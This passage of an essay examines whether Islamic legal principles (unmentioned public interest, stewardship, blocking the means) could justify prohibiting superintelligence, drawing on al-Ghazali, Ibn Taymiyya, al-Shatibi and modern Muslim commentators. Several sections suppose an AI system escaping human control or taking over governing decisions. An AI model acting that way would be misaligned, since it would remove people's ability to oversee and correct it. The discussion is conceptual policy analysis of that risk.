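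Jurists call the remaining interests, which no text supports or rules out, *maslaha mursala*, or unmentioned public interest. According to Mtupah, al-Ghazali accepted such an interest only if it was necessary, certain and universal, and he classed reasoning from such interests with methods that rest on a jurist's imagination. Scholars still disagree about whether he really accepted *maslaha mursala*. *Telaah Kitab al-Mustashfa* (Chadziq, 2024) concludes that he did, as long as the interest agreed with the law's objectives and did not contradict the texts or consensus.

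Al-Ghazali explained the conditions with the case of an enemy army advancing behind Muslim captives used as human shields. If the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will conquer the country and kill all the Muslims, including the captives. But shooting would kill innocent people, which the law forbids. Al-Ghazali allowed the defenders to shoot, reasoning that the captives would die either way and that the law aims to reduce killing where it cannot prevent it.

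Al-Ghazali then changed the details to give two cases in which the killing is not allowed. If the enemy is inside a fortress and shields itself with a captive, the attackers may not shoot, because they can do without the fortress and aren't certain of taking it. If an overloaded ship will sink with everyone aboard unless the passengers throw one person into the sea, they may not do it, because the people on a ship are limited in number and their deaths would not destroy the whole Muslim community. They would also have to choose the victim by lot, and he found no basis in the law for that.

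Human extinction would be universal, since it would kill everyone, including every Muslim. An accident that killed the population of one city would be more like the ship case. Extinction also concerns a necessity, because life is one of the five interests. But in the fortress case, "necessary" also means that there is no alternative. The attackers had one, and a developer could argue that the world does too, such as strict testing or a limit on how capable systems may become. A ban would be necessary in this sense only if milder measures would not work.

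Superintelligence fails the condition of certainty. The defenders in al-Ghazali's story can see the army, but superintelligence would cause extinction only if somebody built it, it escaped control, and it was both able and disposed to kill everyone. Scientists dispute every step. Al-Ghazali did not insist on absolute proof, and he accepted a belief close to certainty where the danger was universal and grave. Even that standard is much stronger than the claim in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which refers to "potential human extinction".

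### Overriding a prohibition and restricting a permission

Al-Ghazali's conditions probably should not be the test for a ban, though. The defenders in his story want to do something that the law forbids in the strongest terms, and if they are mistaken about the enemy's intentions, they will have killed innocent people for nothing. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit something otherwise permissible. If its supporters are mistaken, engineers will have worked on other things and the world will have missed whatever benefits the machine would have brought. Those benefits may be large, and they have to count, but forgoing them is not comparable to killing innocent people.

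Al-Ghazali himself seems to have required less certainty when less was at stake. In the same discussion, he considered a ruler with an empty treasury. If the soldiers left to earn a living, people might fear an invasion. Al-Ghazali let the ruler tax the rich, reasoning that each would pay little compared with what he stood to lose. Taking people's property without their consent is normally forbidden, but he accepted a reasonable fear of invasion as sufficient justification. Although the companies would disagree, restricting a research programme is arguably a lighter imposition than seizing money.

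A serious objection is that the conditions, as Mtupah presents them, apply to any unmentioned interest, whether the jurist wants to permit something or forbid it. This makes some sense, because a jurist who could forbid a lawful thing on a guess could forbid almost anything.

Opponents of superintelligence can cite Taj al-Din al-Subki, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, who held that al-Ghazali set the conditions for being certain that jurists should act on such an interest, and did not rule out acting without them. They can also draw on the Maliki school, which has traditionally been more willing to base rulings on interests that the texts do not mention. The Maliki jurist al-Shatibi required that the interest be intelligible, that it fit the law's objectives, and that it protect a necessity or remove hardship. A Maliki could reasonably find that preventing extinction meets all three conditions.

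A more basic reply is that the texts already cover the interest in avoiding extinction. They never mention superintelligence, but they forbid killing, and Qur'an 2:195 warns people not to throw themselves into destruction. If the relevant interest is human life, the texts support it, and al-Ghazali's conditions for unmentioned interests don't apply.

This classification seems right, but it does not complete the argument for prohibition. Jurists already agree that the law protects life, but they would dispute whether building superintelligence endangers life enough to justify a ban. To decide that, they would turn to the doctrine of blocking the means, which deals with degrees of likelihood.

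A government could also restrict the technology without anyone ruling that God has forbidden it. The Qur'an permits Muslim men to marry Jewish and Christian women, but Umar reportedly told one of his governors, Hudhayfa, to divorce his Jewish wife. When Hudhayfa asked whether the marriage was forbidden, Umar said that it was not, but that he feared its consequences. Later jurists gave rulers a general power to restrict permitted acts in the public interest. A state using this power could prohibit superintelligence on weaker evidence than a mufti would need to rule it forbidden.

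### Whether the objectives can justify any verdict

Critics complain that reasoning from the objectives can support whatever conclusion a jurist already prefers, and superintelligence makes this complaint hard to answer. A developer might argue that Muslims have a duty to build it, citing life because he hopes to cure cancer, intellect because he will educate children, and property because he will make people richer. An opponent can use the same interests to argue that Muslims have a duty to stop the developer.

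Many Muslim jurists have been suspicious of appeals to the objectives of sharia (*maqasid*). The Zahiris, a school that kept to the apparent meaning of the texts, recognised only those purposes that a clear text states. Others hesitated to look for God's purposes because it involved speculation. Kamali recounts that in the late 1960s a doctoral student at al-Azhar had to remove the word *maqasid* from his dissertation title because some of his examiners distrusted it. Kamali favours the objectives but complains of careless use: "Anyone who likes an idea then claims it to be one of the maqāṣid!"

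Defenders of the method reply that it has limits. Al-Ghazali tied interests to a short list that he drew from the texts, and al-Shatibi denied that people's desires determine what counts as a benefit. The twentieth-century Syrian scholar al-Buti required that an interest fall within the law's objectives, not contradict the Qur'an, the hadith or a sound analogy, and not sacrifice a more important interest. Most jurists also rejected the view of al-Tufi, a Hanbali who died in 1316, that public interest prevails over texts and consensus in worldly dealings.

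These limits exclude some arguments about superintelligence. A government could not justify building it for national prestige, because prestige is not among the protected interests, and a company could not defend it just by showing that customers wanted it. But when both sides rely on a genuine necessity and neither contradicts a text, all that remains is to compare the two interests, and al-Buti's last restriction requires that comparison without determining which interest prevails.

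The objectives still limit what a jurist can argue. If scientists showed that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, hardly any jurist could use the objectives to permit it. The criticism is strongest where the evidence is disputed and a jurist's sympathies can influence how he reads it. Kamali wants scholars to develop a more exact method to limit arbitrary use of the objectives. He also concedes that the objectives express values and are not legal rulings, so a jurist who wanted to prohibit superintelligence would have to combine them with a more specific rule.

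## Human stewardship and the limits it sets on what may be built

A loss of human control that killed nobody is hard to place under the five classical objectives, but a jurist could easily say that people had failed as stewards of the earth. Many Muslims find this role of stewardship (*khilafa*) in Qur'an 2:30 and describe it as a trust for which people answer to God. An opponent of superintelligence could argue that people who hold such a trust may not build something to run the world in their place. This argument is fairly strong against handing over power but weaker against building the machine, and it relies on a word whose meaning Muslims dispute.

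### Four verses

In Qur'an 2:30 God tells the angels that He will place a *khalifa* on the earth. The angels ask whether He will place someone there who causes corruption and sheds blood, and He replies that He knows what they do not. He then teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels cannot recite, and commands them to bow to Adam.

In 33:72 God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. The human being accepts it, and the verse calls him unjust and ignorant. Al-Qurtubi reports that most scholars took the trust to mean all the duties of religion. Al-Tabari, a historian and commentator who died in 923, included the obligations people owe one another, such as returning property that a neighbour left with them.

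In Quran 11:61, the prophet Salih reminds his people, the Thamud, that God brought them forth from the earth and settled them in it. The Arabic verb translated as "settled" can also mean that God asked them to build the earth up. In 4:119, Satan vows to mislead people and command them to slit the ears of cattle and alter God's creation.

Only 4:119 describes something people should not do to the created world. To use the other three against superintelligence, a jurist has to infer from the role God gave people that there is a limit on what they may build.

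### Deputy or successor

*Khalifa* ordinarily means someone who comes after another and takes their place. Commentators have disagreed about whose place Adam took. Shavarani (2024), in *The Position of Humanity in Islamic Environmental Theology*, cites the eighth-century commentator Muqatil, who thought that jinn (invisible beings who, in Islamic belief, have moral duties as people do) had lived on the earth before Adam and shed blood there. This would explain how the angels could predict bloodshed. *The Multiplicity of Caliphs and the Unity of the Ummah*, an Arabic study of the caliphate, objects that the jinn never left, so Adam shared the earth with them. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator, thought the verse meant that human generations would succeed one another.

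Others take *khalifa* to mean God's deputy. The Qur'an never uses the phrase "*khalifa* of God", and Shavarani argues that the idea entered theology from politics. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, refused the title and said he was the successor of God's Messenger, but the Umayyad and Abbasid caliphs accepted it. According to Shavarani, al-Tabari was the first commentator to apply the idea to verse 2:30. Al-Tabari meant Adam and those after him who judge justly among God's creatures, so a deputy in his sense was something like a righteous ruler. Sufi writers and later commentators extended the title to everyone.

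islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, which summarises a book by the Sudanese scholar Ja'far Sheikh Idris, stresses instead that al-Tabari gave "successor" as the word's primary sense. The two accounts are compatible, since al-Tabari recorded several opinions and a commentator can apply a word beyond its primary sense.

Ibn Taymiyya rejected the term "deputy of God". He argued that a deputy acts for someone who has died or gone away, whereas God is always alive and present and needs nobody. He preferred to call God the *khalifa* (deputy) of human beings, citing a hadith in which the Prophet, setting out on a journey, asks God to take his place in looking after his family. He also said that whoever gives God a deputy associates a partner with Him.

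Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee for fatwas made the same point about absence when it ruled that Muslims should not describe themselves as God's *khalifas* on earth. IslamQA's *No one is described as the khaleefah of Allaah* reproduces the ruling alongside some older opinions. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, listed the use of the title for rulers among disliked expressions. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century Shafi'i judge, reported that most scholars forbade it, while some allowed it because a ruler carries out God's laws.

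Some writers still defend the phrase. My Religion Islam's *Allah has caliphs* cites Qur'an 38:26, where God makes David a *khalifa* and tells him to judge with justice. *The Multiplicity of Caliphs and the Unity of the Ummah* answers the objection about absence by arguing that a deputy can act while the person who appointed him is present. God might appoint a deputy to test or honour him, without needing any help.

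Ibn Taymiyya's objection seems persuasive against the claim that people stand in for God, but it does little to weaken the claim that God gave them responsibilities, which Ibn Taymiyya never doubted. Qur'an 6:165 says that God made people successors on the earth to test them through what He gave them. An opponent of superintelligence can therefore accept the term "successor" and base the argument on the trust in 33:72.

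God's power to replace people doesn't give them permission to build their own replacements. The word "successor" could suggest otherwise, because if God replaced the jinn with people, perhaps He intends machines to replace people. But God replaced the jinn Himself, and He also does the replacing in the Permanent Committee's fatwa and in Qur'an 47:38. The fatwa says that whenever a nation perishes God raises another to succeed it, and the verse warns believers that He can replace them if they turn away.

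### How stewardship acquired its modern meaning

Medieval scholars wrote little about stewardship as a task for all humanity. Madrasa Discourses' *Islamic Vicegerency* describes humanity's role in the world as a marginal question in medieval Muslim thought that became pressing when Muslims encountered modernity. Some critics go further and blame the whole idea of humanity as God's deputy on Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida, two Egypt-based reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chauki Lazhar, who teaches at Qatar University, rejects this, citing sayings attributed to the Prophet and the earliest Muslims. But according to Berriah's 2024 review of Lazhar's *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture*, Lazhar agrees that classical scholars left the concept vague and that modern writers produced most of the theory.

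Modern writers have also used the idea for different purposes. The twentieth-century Islamists Mawdudi and Qutb connected it with sovereignty and the duty to implement God's law through a state. islam.wiki calls this reading a meaning into the text. Environmentalists use the idea to argue that people must look after nature. Murad (2015), in *Vicegerency and Nature*, says one of the movement's main rallying cries is that humanity is both God's vicegerent and nature's steward. Shavarani thinks this was a mistake, because the idea of a deputy encourages people to dominate nature. He would rather call people God's servants, a title the Qur'an does use and which implies humility.

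Muslim environmentalists have used stewardship to argue against fossil fuels, which jurists permit. In the Islamic Declaration on Global Climate Change, Muslim scholars and activists meeting in Istanbul in 2015 called on rich and oil-producing states to phase out greenhouse gas emissions by the middle of the century, but they did not declare petrol forbidden. Stewardship has no agreed conditions like the ones al-Ghazali set for public interest, so it works better as a reason for a policy than as a rule a mufti can use to decide whether an act is a sin.

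### From the trust to a prohibition

An argument for prohibition could run as follows:

1. God has entrusted people with the care and government of the earth.
2. Each person answers to God for their share of that trust.
3. People cannot pass the trust to something that bears no responsibility.
4. Superintelligence would take over the decisions that the trust covers.
5. People may therefore not build superintelligence.

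The trust may not include government. Most scholars thought it meant religious duties, and Muslims could still pray and fast if a machine ran the economy. But religious duties also include judging fairly and caring for dependants, and Quran 4:58 commands people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them and to judge with justice. Even Ibn Taymiyya, the best-known critic of the phrase "deputy of God", considered public office a trust and built a treatise on government around that verse.

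Ibn Taymiyya's treatise also offers an answer to developers who might argue that a trust should go to whoever can best carry it out. He looked for two qualities in an official, strength and trustworthiness. Strength meant competence at the particular job, and a superintelligent system would have more of it than any human candidate. Trustworthiness, he wrote, comes from fearing God. A Muslim who doubts that a machine can fear God could conclude that it is unqualified, however well it governs.

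Personal accountability is a much firmer basis for the argument. According to Qur'an 6:164, nobody bears another's burden, and in a famous hadith the Prophet calls every person a shepherd who is responsible for a flock. But God burdens nobody beyond their capacity (2:286). If one company's machine seized control, everyone else would lose the power to govern, and therefore the duty to do so, so they would not have betrayed the trust. The builders would have sinned by making it impossible for others to carry out their duties.

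Shafi'i jurists hold that someone who pours away his only water for no reason after the time for prayer has begun commits a sin, even though he may then purify himself with clean earth and his prayer is valid. A jurist could reason that if it is wrong to destroy one's means of washing, it is far worse to destroy humanity's means of governing itself.

The claim that people cannot transfer the trust needs the most care, because Muslims delegate tasks all the time. At a November 2025 conference reported in NAAIMS's *Islam and AI*, Esra Ukallo of Ibn Haldun University asked whether Muslim doctors could delegate responsibility to medical AI. She argued that current systems lack legal capacity because they have no intention or consciousness. They are instruments, so a doctor who follows bad advice from one cannot transfer the blame to it. But Ukallo lets doctors delegate technical work, and objects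 only when they abandon their moral responsibility.

The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) similarly objects to giving AI authority over knowledge. These arguments concern what people do with a machine once they have it. A doctor who owns a highly capable diagnostic system and takes responsibility for every decision has done nothing wrong by Ukallo's standard.

Islamic law has rules for delegating a task to a creature that bears no responsibility. Qur'an 5:4 permits Muslims to eat what their trained hunting animals catch. The hunter says God's name as he releases the dog, and the law treats the dog as his instrument, much like an arrow. Jurists commonly require that the dog goes when he sends it and stops when he calls it off. The Prophet also told a hunter not to eat the game if the dog had eaten from it, because the dog might have caught the animal for itself.

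If a jurist extended these rules to AI, a machine's lack of responsibility would not disqualify it, provided it acted for the people who sent it and stopped when they told it to. An uncontrollable superintelligence would fail this test, like a dog that hunts for itself, but a controllable one could be a lawful instrument. The analogy is loose, since a bad hunt means only a lost meal, and a jurist might demand much more before letting an instrument govern people. Still, it suggests that the claim about transfer is too broad.

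A developer might also argue that superintelligence could bear responsibility. Islam already recognises non-human beings as responsible, since Qur'an 51:56 says that God created both jinn and people to worship Him. At the same conference, Mostafa Amini and Anwar Ouassini compared AI with jinn and angels when discussing which legal categories might suit it. But Muslims believe that jinn have duties because revelation addresses them, and no verse addresses machines. Even if a machine did answer to God for its own acts, people would still have to answer for putting it in charge.

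The remaining claim, that superintelligence would take over people's decisions, is a prediction. A system can be better than people at a task without having authority over it, so a government could in principle consult a superintelligent adviser and still decide for itself. Opponents would reply that officials would soon stop overruling an adviser that was usually right, and that a sufficiently capable system might act without permission. If either reply is right, building the machine leads to the loss of the trust. But the prohibition would then rest on the doctrine of blocking the means, under which jurists prohibit an act because of its likely result.

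So the argument supports a ban on deliberately making a machine sovereign over people, but it supports a ban on building superintelligence only if people would lose control of it or give that control up. A jurist who accepted the claim about transfer without qualification might go further and favour a ban that would remain even if the control problem were technically solved.

### Three Muslim writers on superintelligence

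Three recent texts by Muslims apply these ideas to advanced AI at some length, though none is a fatwa.

Anouar Majid, a Moroccan-American professor emeritus at the University of New England, is the most hostile to the technology. In Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* he draws on the historian David Noble, who traced modern technology to a medieval Christian hope of recovering the powers Adam lost in the Fall. Majid believes that AI's promoters now want to replace Adam's descendants altogether. He cites Elon Musk's remark that humanity might be a "biological bootloader", a small program that starts a larger one, for digital superintelligence. In his view, God chose a creature of clay as His vicegerent over angels of light, so machines that displace Adam resemble Satan, who refused to bow to him.

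Majid calls the AI project a grave form of disbelief, but he doesn't ask for a ban. He mentions a group of Haredi rabbis in New York who condemned AI in 2023, and says that Muslim scholars have "a golden opportunity to give their own opinions". He concludes that religious people should take the project very seriously.

Majid's historical argument would probably not persuade a jurist, since Islamic law doesn't forbid a thing because of the religious hopes of the people who first imagined it. He also attributes the wish to replace humanity to the whole field, based on quotations from a few enthusiasts. But if a developer did intend to replace humanity, the project would have trouble meeting the Fiqh Academy's condition of a lawful purpose.

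Majid's reading of the Adam story is more useful, because it implies that greater ability does not give a being a better claim to the earth. God taught Adam the names Himself, and the angels bowed because God commanded it, so the story does not suggest that whoever knows most should take over. This answers a critic who could object that God showed the angels Adam's fitness through his knowledge of the names, and that a superintelligent machine would know more names than anyone.

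Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, is more interested in the illusions that surround AI than in superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published his essay, *The Future and the Artificial* (Chaudhary, 2024), a year before it released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Chaudhary compares AI researchers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes and so helped to keep a tyrant in power. He also recalls al-Samiri, who persuaded the Israelites to melt down their gold and make a calf that seemed to low. Chaudhary writes that companies similarly melt down humanity's art and writing to make language models, which some people come to venerate.

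Chaudhary asks for "the option to say no", meaning that individuals and communities should be able to refuse AI in their devices, services and institutions without being disadvantaged. This is much weaker than a prohibition, because others could still build and use whatever they liked.

His comparison also doesn't fit superintelligence well. The sorcerers' snakes were harmless once people saw through the trick, and Chaudhary speaks of artificial general intelligence as a fantasy, but those who fear extinction think the machine's abilities would be real. His principle about refusal may help them more than his diagnosis. A community that can decline a chatbot still can't decline the effects of a superintelligent system that has escaped control in another country. If the option to refuse matters as much as Chaudhary says, one could argue, though he does not, that nobody should build a system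 that would remove it for everyone.

The editorial closest to the campaign for a ban is Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026), published on 29 November on Iqra, a Canadian Muslim website. It responds to a lecture in Toronto by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to the fears of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and repeats Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction. The editorial contrasts angels, who have great power and no pride, with Iblis (Satan), who thought himself better than Adam. It argues that AI that helps doctors and newcomers to a country can make people responsible stewards, but that the race to superintelligence risks turning a tool into a god and making people feel obsolete.

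The editorial briefly makes the accountability argument that people answer for their own deeds, so they cannot hand moral responsibility to an autonomous machine. It then supports the call by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, for global limits on superintelligence, along with independent safety audits and a voice for faith communities. Both men signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the editors may have had a prohibition in mind, but "limits" could equally mean licensing or a cap on capability. The editorial also says Muslims should welcome the good that technology brings. It is an unsigned commentary and doesn't claim to be a legal ruling, so it is better evidence of Muslim opinion than of Islamic law.

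### Altering and imitating God's creation

Some Muslims object to advanced technology because they think it tampers with creation. Quran 4:119, in which Satan vows to make people change God's creation, is broadly worded, but jurists have applied it narrowly. The Prophet's companion Ibn Mas'ud used its language against women who tattooed themselves or had their teeth filed for beauty. Al-Tabari thought "God's creation" meant God's religion, so the sin was forbidding what God allows and allowing what He forbids. Ibn Ashur did not count changes made to the body for a good purpose, such as circumcision and cutting one's nails, as part of Satan's plan.

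Building a computer does not alter anyone's body. If making silicon chips from sand counted as the forbidden alteration of creation, so would making bricks from clay, and few industries would be lawful. The verse is more relevant to proposals for merging people with machines.

Engels's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* discusses *fitra*, the natural disposition with which God created people. In describing it, Qur'an 30:30 says there is no altering God's creation, which can mean either that people must not change human nature or that they cannot. Engels finds that Muslim writers tend to accept technology that restores a lost function but distrust attempts to transform the human condition. Intelligent machines trouble them less, Engels adds, than the idea of treating humanity as material to be endlessly redesigned. A jurist could use *fitra* to oppose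 a future in which people had to merge with superintelligence to keep up with it, but not to oppose every superintelligent system.

The charge of imitating God's creation comes from hadiths about images. In one, God asks who does greater wrong than a person who sets out to create as He creates, and challenges such people to create a grain or an ant. In another, God will command image-makers on the Day of Judgement to bring their work to life, and they will fail. A critic could say that AI companies hoping to make something that thinks are attempting what these hadiths condemn.

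Jurists have never agreed on how far the prohibition extends. Most forbid statues of people and animals but allow pictures of trees and other things without souls. Many Malikis considered flat pictures of living things disliked at most. Most jurists allow children's dolls, because the Prophet's wife Aisha had them. When photography arrived, al-Muti'i, the jurist who had written about the telegraph, permitted it, arguing that a camera captures a shadow or reflection that God has already created.

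These disagreements carry over to humanoid robots. Engels writes that Muslim authorities unanimously condemn robots in human form, but he cites no ruling, and unanimity would be surprising given the range of opinion on images. A strict jurist would probably class a lifelike android as a statue, while a more permissive one might compare it to a doll or allow it where it meets a need, such as nursing. In 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. This was a publicity gesture, not a religious ruling, but religious condemnation evidently did not prevent it.

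A superintelligent program does not need a face or a body, so it is not an image in any ordinary sense. To extend the prohibition on images to it by analogy, a jurist would first have to decide why images are forbidden. Some scholars say that statues led earlier peoples into idolatry, which would be a reason to condemn worshipping the machine. Others say that the image-maker imitates God's act of creation. That reason fits better, but it would also forbid machines that simulate human intelligence. The Academy permitted those machines, so it cannot have thought that imitating a mind was forbidden in itself.

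The maker's intention could change the verdict. Al-Nawawi reported that the severest threats in these hadiths apply to someone who makes images for people to worship or who means to rival God's creation. An engineer who wants to cure diseases intends neither, but the threats might more plausibly apply to one who boasted of creating a god.

### Stewardship as a command to build

Many Muslims draw the opposite lesson from the same texts. Al-Jassas, a Hanafi jurist who died in 981, inferred from Quran 11:61 that people have a duty to develop the earth by farming, planting and building. Some Shafi'is reasoned that the verb in this verse expresses a request, and that an unqualified request from God creates an obligation. On this reading, a person who refuses to build may be neglecting the trust.

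In *Islam and Modern Life*, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan calls humanity God's steward and argues that the universe serves people and operates by laws, which gives Muslims a reason to investigate those laws through science. Khan belonged to the Ahmadiyya, a movement that most other Muslims consider outside Islam, but his reasoning is common among modern Muslims. A supporter of superintelligence could use it to present superintelligence as the greatest instrument of investigation anyone has made.

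According to Lazhar, most modern writers identify stewardship with building, populating and using the earth. He objects that Quran 51:56 gives worship as the purpose of human life. He also doubts that using the earth's resources can count as acting on God's behalf, since God never needed to use them Himself. Lazhar defines stewardship as preserving, and where necessary restoring, the balance that God established in the soul, in society and in nature. He does not apply this definition to superintelligence, but an opponent of the technology could argue that a machine more powerful than any government would destroy the balance in society. A supporter could reply that it would repair the damage people have done to nature.

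The story of the Thamud also complicates the command to build. They were gifted builders who carved houses out of mountains. In 7:74 Salih tells them to remember that God made them successors to an earlier people, and warns them not to spread corruption on the earth. They ignore him, and God destroys them. Salih does not criticise their skill, but he plainly does not think it entitles them to do as they like.

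A general duty to develop the earth also doesn't require anyone to build a particular thing. A society that grows food, runs hospitals and uses limited AI in its laboratories has fulfilled the duty as al-Jassas described it. The command to build is therefore good evidence against a ban on all AI, but much weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence alone.

People who read stewardship as a command to build and people who read it as a trust could probably agree that nobody should build a machine that escapes human control, since it would no longer serve people. They would still disagree about a superintelligent system that obeyed its owners perfectly. The rules on hunting dogs would favour permitting it, but a critic could say that people who left every important decision to it had abandoned the trust.

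## Blocking the means to harm

Under the principle of blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i'*), jurists prohibit an otherwise permitted act because it leads to a prohibited harm. They use this principle to decide how likely a disaster must be before they may forbid the activity that could cause it, a question that the objectives of sharia and the idea of stewardship leave open. The principle suits superintelligence fairly well, since writing software and running computers are harmless in themselves. However, the schools disagree about how much risk justifies a prohibition, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the extinction risk falls roughly in the range where they disagree most.

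### What the principle covers

Kamali's *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence* limits the principle to cases where an act and its expected result differ in value, as when a lawful sale is likely to lead to something unlawful. If the act is bad in itself, ordinary rules already forbid it. The principle can apply even if the expected result never happens. For example, Islamic law forbids a man and a woman who are neither related nor married from being alone together in private because this could lead to adultery, and they do wrong even if it doesn't.

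The main text is Qur'an 6:108, which tells Muslims not to insult the idols that other people worship, in case the worshippers insult God in return. Denouncing idolatry is normally praiseworthy, and a Muslim might do it with good motives, but the verse forbids the insult because of the likely response. *The Tenth Source*, an English account of the principle in Maliki legal theory, adds a report that the idolaters had threatened to retaliate this way, so the Muslims had good reason to expect it.

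Jurists also cite Quran 2:104. Muslims used to ask for the Prophet's attention with the word *ra'ina*, and some of his Jewish opponents in Medina twisted it into an insult. The verse told Muslims to use a different word, although their own use of *ra'ina* was innocent.

Several hadiths follow the same pattern. The Prophet forbade lenders to accept gifts from their debtors, since a gift could be interest in disguise. He also refused to execute hypocrites who had betrayed the Muslims, because people would say that Muhammad killed his own companions. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, collected ninety-nine such proofs. He argued that a king who forbade his soldiers to do something but left every way of doing it open would be contradicting himself, and that God's law must be at least as consistent as a king's.

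These texts establish that a good intention does not make a dangerous means lawful. Even if a company sincerely hopes to cure cancer with superintelligence, a jurist would still have to ask where the project was likely to lead. The texts are less useful for deciding how much people should give up to avoid a harm, because the Muslims gave up nothing by changing one word, while a ban on superintelligence could require people to give up a great deal.

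### Three ways of sorting the means

Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, classified means to harm by whether jurists agreed on prohibiting them. All jurists prohibit digging a well in a public road, poisoning food, and insulting idols in front of someone who may insult God in response. No jurist prohibits growing grapes, even though someone may make wine from them.

Jurists disagree about certain credit sales. In al-Qarafi's example, a man sells goods for ten dirhams, payable in a month, and buys them back for five in cash before the month ends. He has his goods back and has in effect lent five dirhams in return for ten. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, forbade this arrangement as disguised interest. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, allowed it because each sale was valid in form.

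Al-Shatibi sorted means by how likely they are to cause harm:

| Likelihood of harm | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | digging a pit beside a doorway in the dark | forbidden in all four Sunni schools |
| Predominant | selling weapons during a civil war, or grapes to a winemaker | forbidden by Malikis and Hanbalis; accounts of the other schools differ |
| Frequent but not predominant | credit sales that may disguise interest | forbidden by Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, allowed by Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i |
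| Rare | digging a well where nobody is likely to fall in, or growing grapes | permitted in all four Sunni schools |

"Certain" is used a little loosely here. Kamali writes of near-certainty, and in his version of the example a visitor is "very likely" to fall into the pit. Jurists also disagree about who pays when a lawful act causes damage, as when a man digs a well in his own house and his neighbour's wall collapses. That dispute hardly matters for human extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate.

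Ibn al-Qayyim classified acts by both intention and outcome. Some acts lead to harm by their nature, as drinking wine leads to drunkenness. Some are lawful but done for a forbidden end, such as marrying a divorced woman only so that she can return to her first husband. Others are lawful and done without bad intention but are likely to do more harm than good, such as insulting idols in front of their worshippers. The remaining acts may do harm but are more likely to bring benefit, such as telling the truth to a tyrant, and Ibn al-Qayyim would not block these. *The Tenth Source* objects that drinking wine is a harm in itself and does not belong in a list of means.

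Hardly any developer of superintelligence wants to kill everyone, so intention does little to settle whether the project should be blocked. A jurist who followed Ibn al-Qayyim would therefore have to ask whether it is more like insulting the idols, which he blocks, or telling the truth to a tyrant, which he allows. In the original Arabic, the well-intentioned acts he blocks usually lead to harm, and the harm outweighs their benefit. A project with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction would probably not lead to that harm, but the loss could still outweigh the benefit, so it would meet only the second condition. Ibn al-Qayyim seems not to have provided for a harm that is both unlikely and enormous.

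### Why the schools disagree

*The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for Malik's broad use of the principle. He looked at what acts lead to in practice, and thought that people should guard against a frequent harm even if it occurs less than half the time. He also let the duty not to hurt others prevail over the presumption that an act is permitted once the harms became numerous. Finally, he could point to hadiths that forbid acts that might cause harm but are unlikely to. For instance, the Prophet forbade a woman to travel without a male relative, although most such journeys presumably ended safely.

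Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i replied that a sale is lawful unless it is known or very likely to lead to something forbidden. Al-Shafi'i also thought that the law should deal with what people can prove and leave hidden motives to God. Malik considered a marriage invalid if the man did not intend it to last, but al-Shafi'i accepted it as long as nothing in the contract was wrong.

Scholars disagree about which schools accept the principle of blocking the means. Carr's *Does the Shafi’i school use Sadd al-Dharia’ as a source of law?* answers that it does not. Kamali agrees that Hanafis and Shafi'is do not recognise it as a principle in its own right, because they can reach the necessary rulings by analogy and other methods. But Jasser Auda's *Maqāṣid as Philosophy of Islamic Law* lists both schools among the principle's supporters. *Pemikiran Imam al-Syafi‘i Mengenai Sadd al-Dhara’i‘ Sebagai Sumber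 Hukum*, by Wan Hassan, Abdullah and Man, finds that al-Shafi'i left the principle off his list of sources but applied it indirectly in many of his opinions. Much of this disagreement is about labels. Al-Qarafi claimed only that Malikis block the means more than others do.

The credit sale is also an imperfect guide to what these schools would say about superintelligence. Jurists are suspicious of the sale because the parties may be hiding a loan, and al-Shafi'i did not want to judge hidden motives. AI companies state their aim openly, and the main danger is an accident. The well in the road is a closer comparison, since someone can dig it without wanting anyone to fall in. A Shafi'i who allows credit sales could therefore consistently take a stricter view of superintelligence, although he would still want strong evidence of the danger.

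Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century Zahiri jurist from Muslim Spain, rejected the principle altogether. The encyclopedia entry *Ibn Hazm* explains that he argued against the Malikis that people must obey God's law literally, without additions. On this view, forbidding a lawful act because of what might follow adds to the law. He mocked the principle by suggesting that its supporters should also castrate men in case they commit adultery and cut down vines in case someone makes wine.

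Even Ibn Hazm would not let a merchant sell grapes to a buyer who was certain to make wine from them, because the Qur'an forbids helping others to sin. He would presumably have condemned a machine that was certain to kill people, but he would not have condemned one merely because it would probably kill them.

Shia jurists do not adopt the principle by name either. According to *Sad al-Dharāʾiʿ* (2025), a conference paper on Shia legal theory, they developed their own preventive reasoning from the ban on assisting sin, from precaution, and from a principle they call "closing the doors". A *marja* who wanted to prohibit superintelligence would probably start with one of these.

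### Naming the act and the harm

A jurist applies the principle by identifying the means and the harm, then estimating how likely the means is to cause the harm. The ruling follows from that estimate.

"Building superintelligence" covers many acts by different people, so it is too vague to be the means. Kamali distinguishes a means from a preliminary, which must happen before an act but does not point towards it. A thief may take a train to the house he robs, but riding a train is neutral, so it is only a preliminary to the theft. General research on how computers learn is much like the train ride, since it serves translation and medicine as well as superintelligence. A jurist who blocked it would be close to forbidding vineyards because grapes can be made into wine.

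Whether selling chips is permissible depends on the buyer. Selling a few processors to a hospital raises no problem, but selling a hundred thousand to a company that says it intends to build superintelligence is more like selling grapes to a winemaker. A large training run, which uses enormous computing power to produce a new system, is the most direct means to harm, because the dangerous system would not exist without it.

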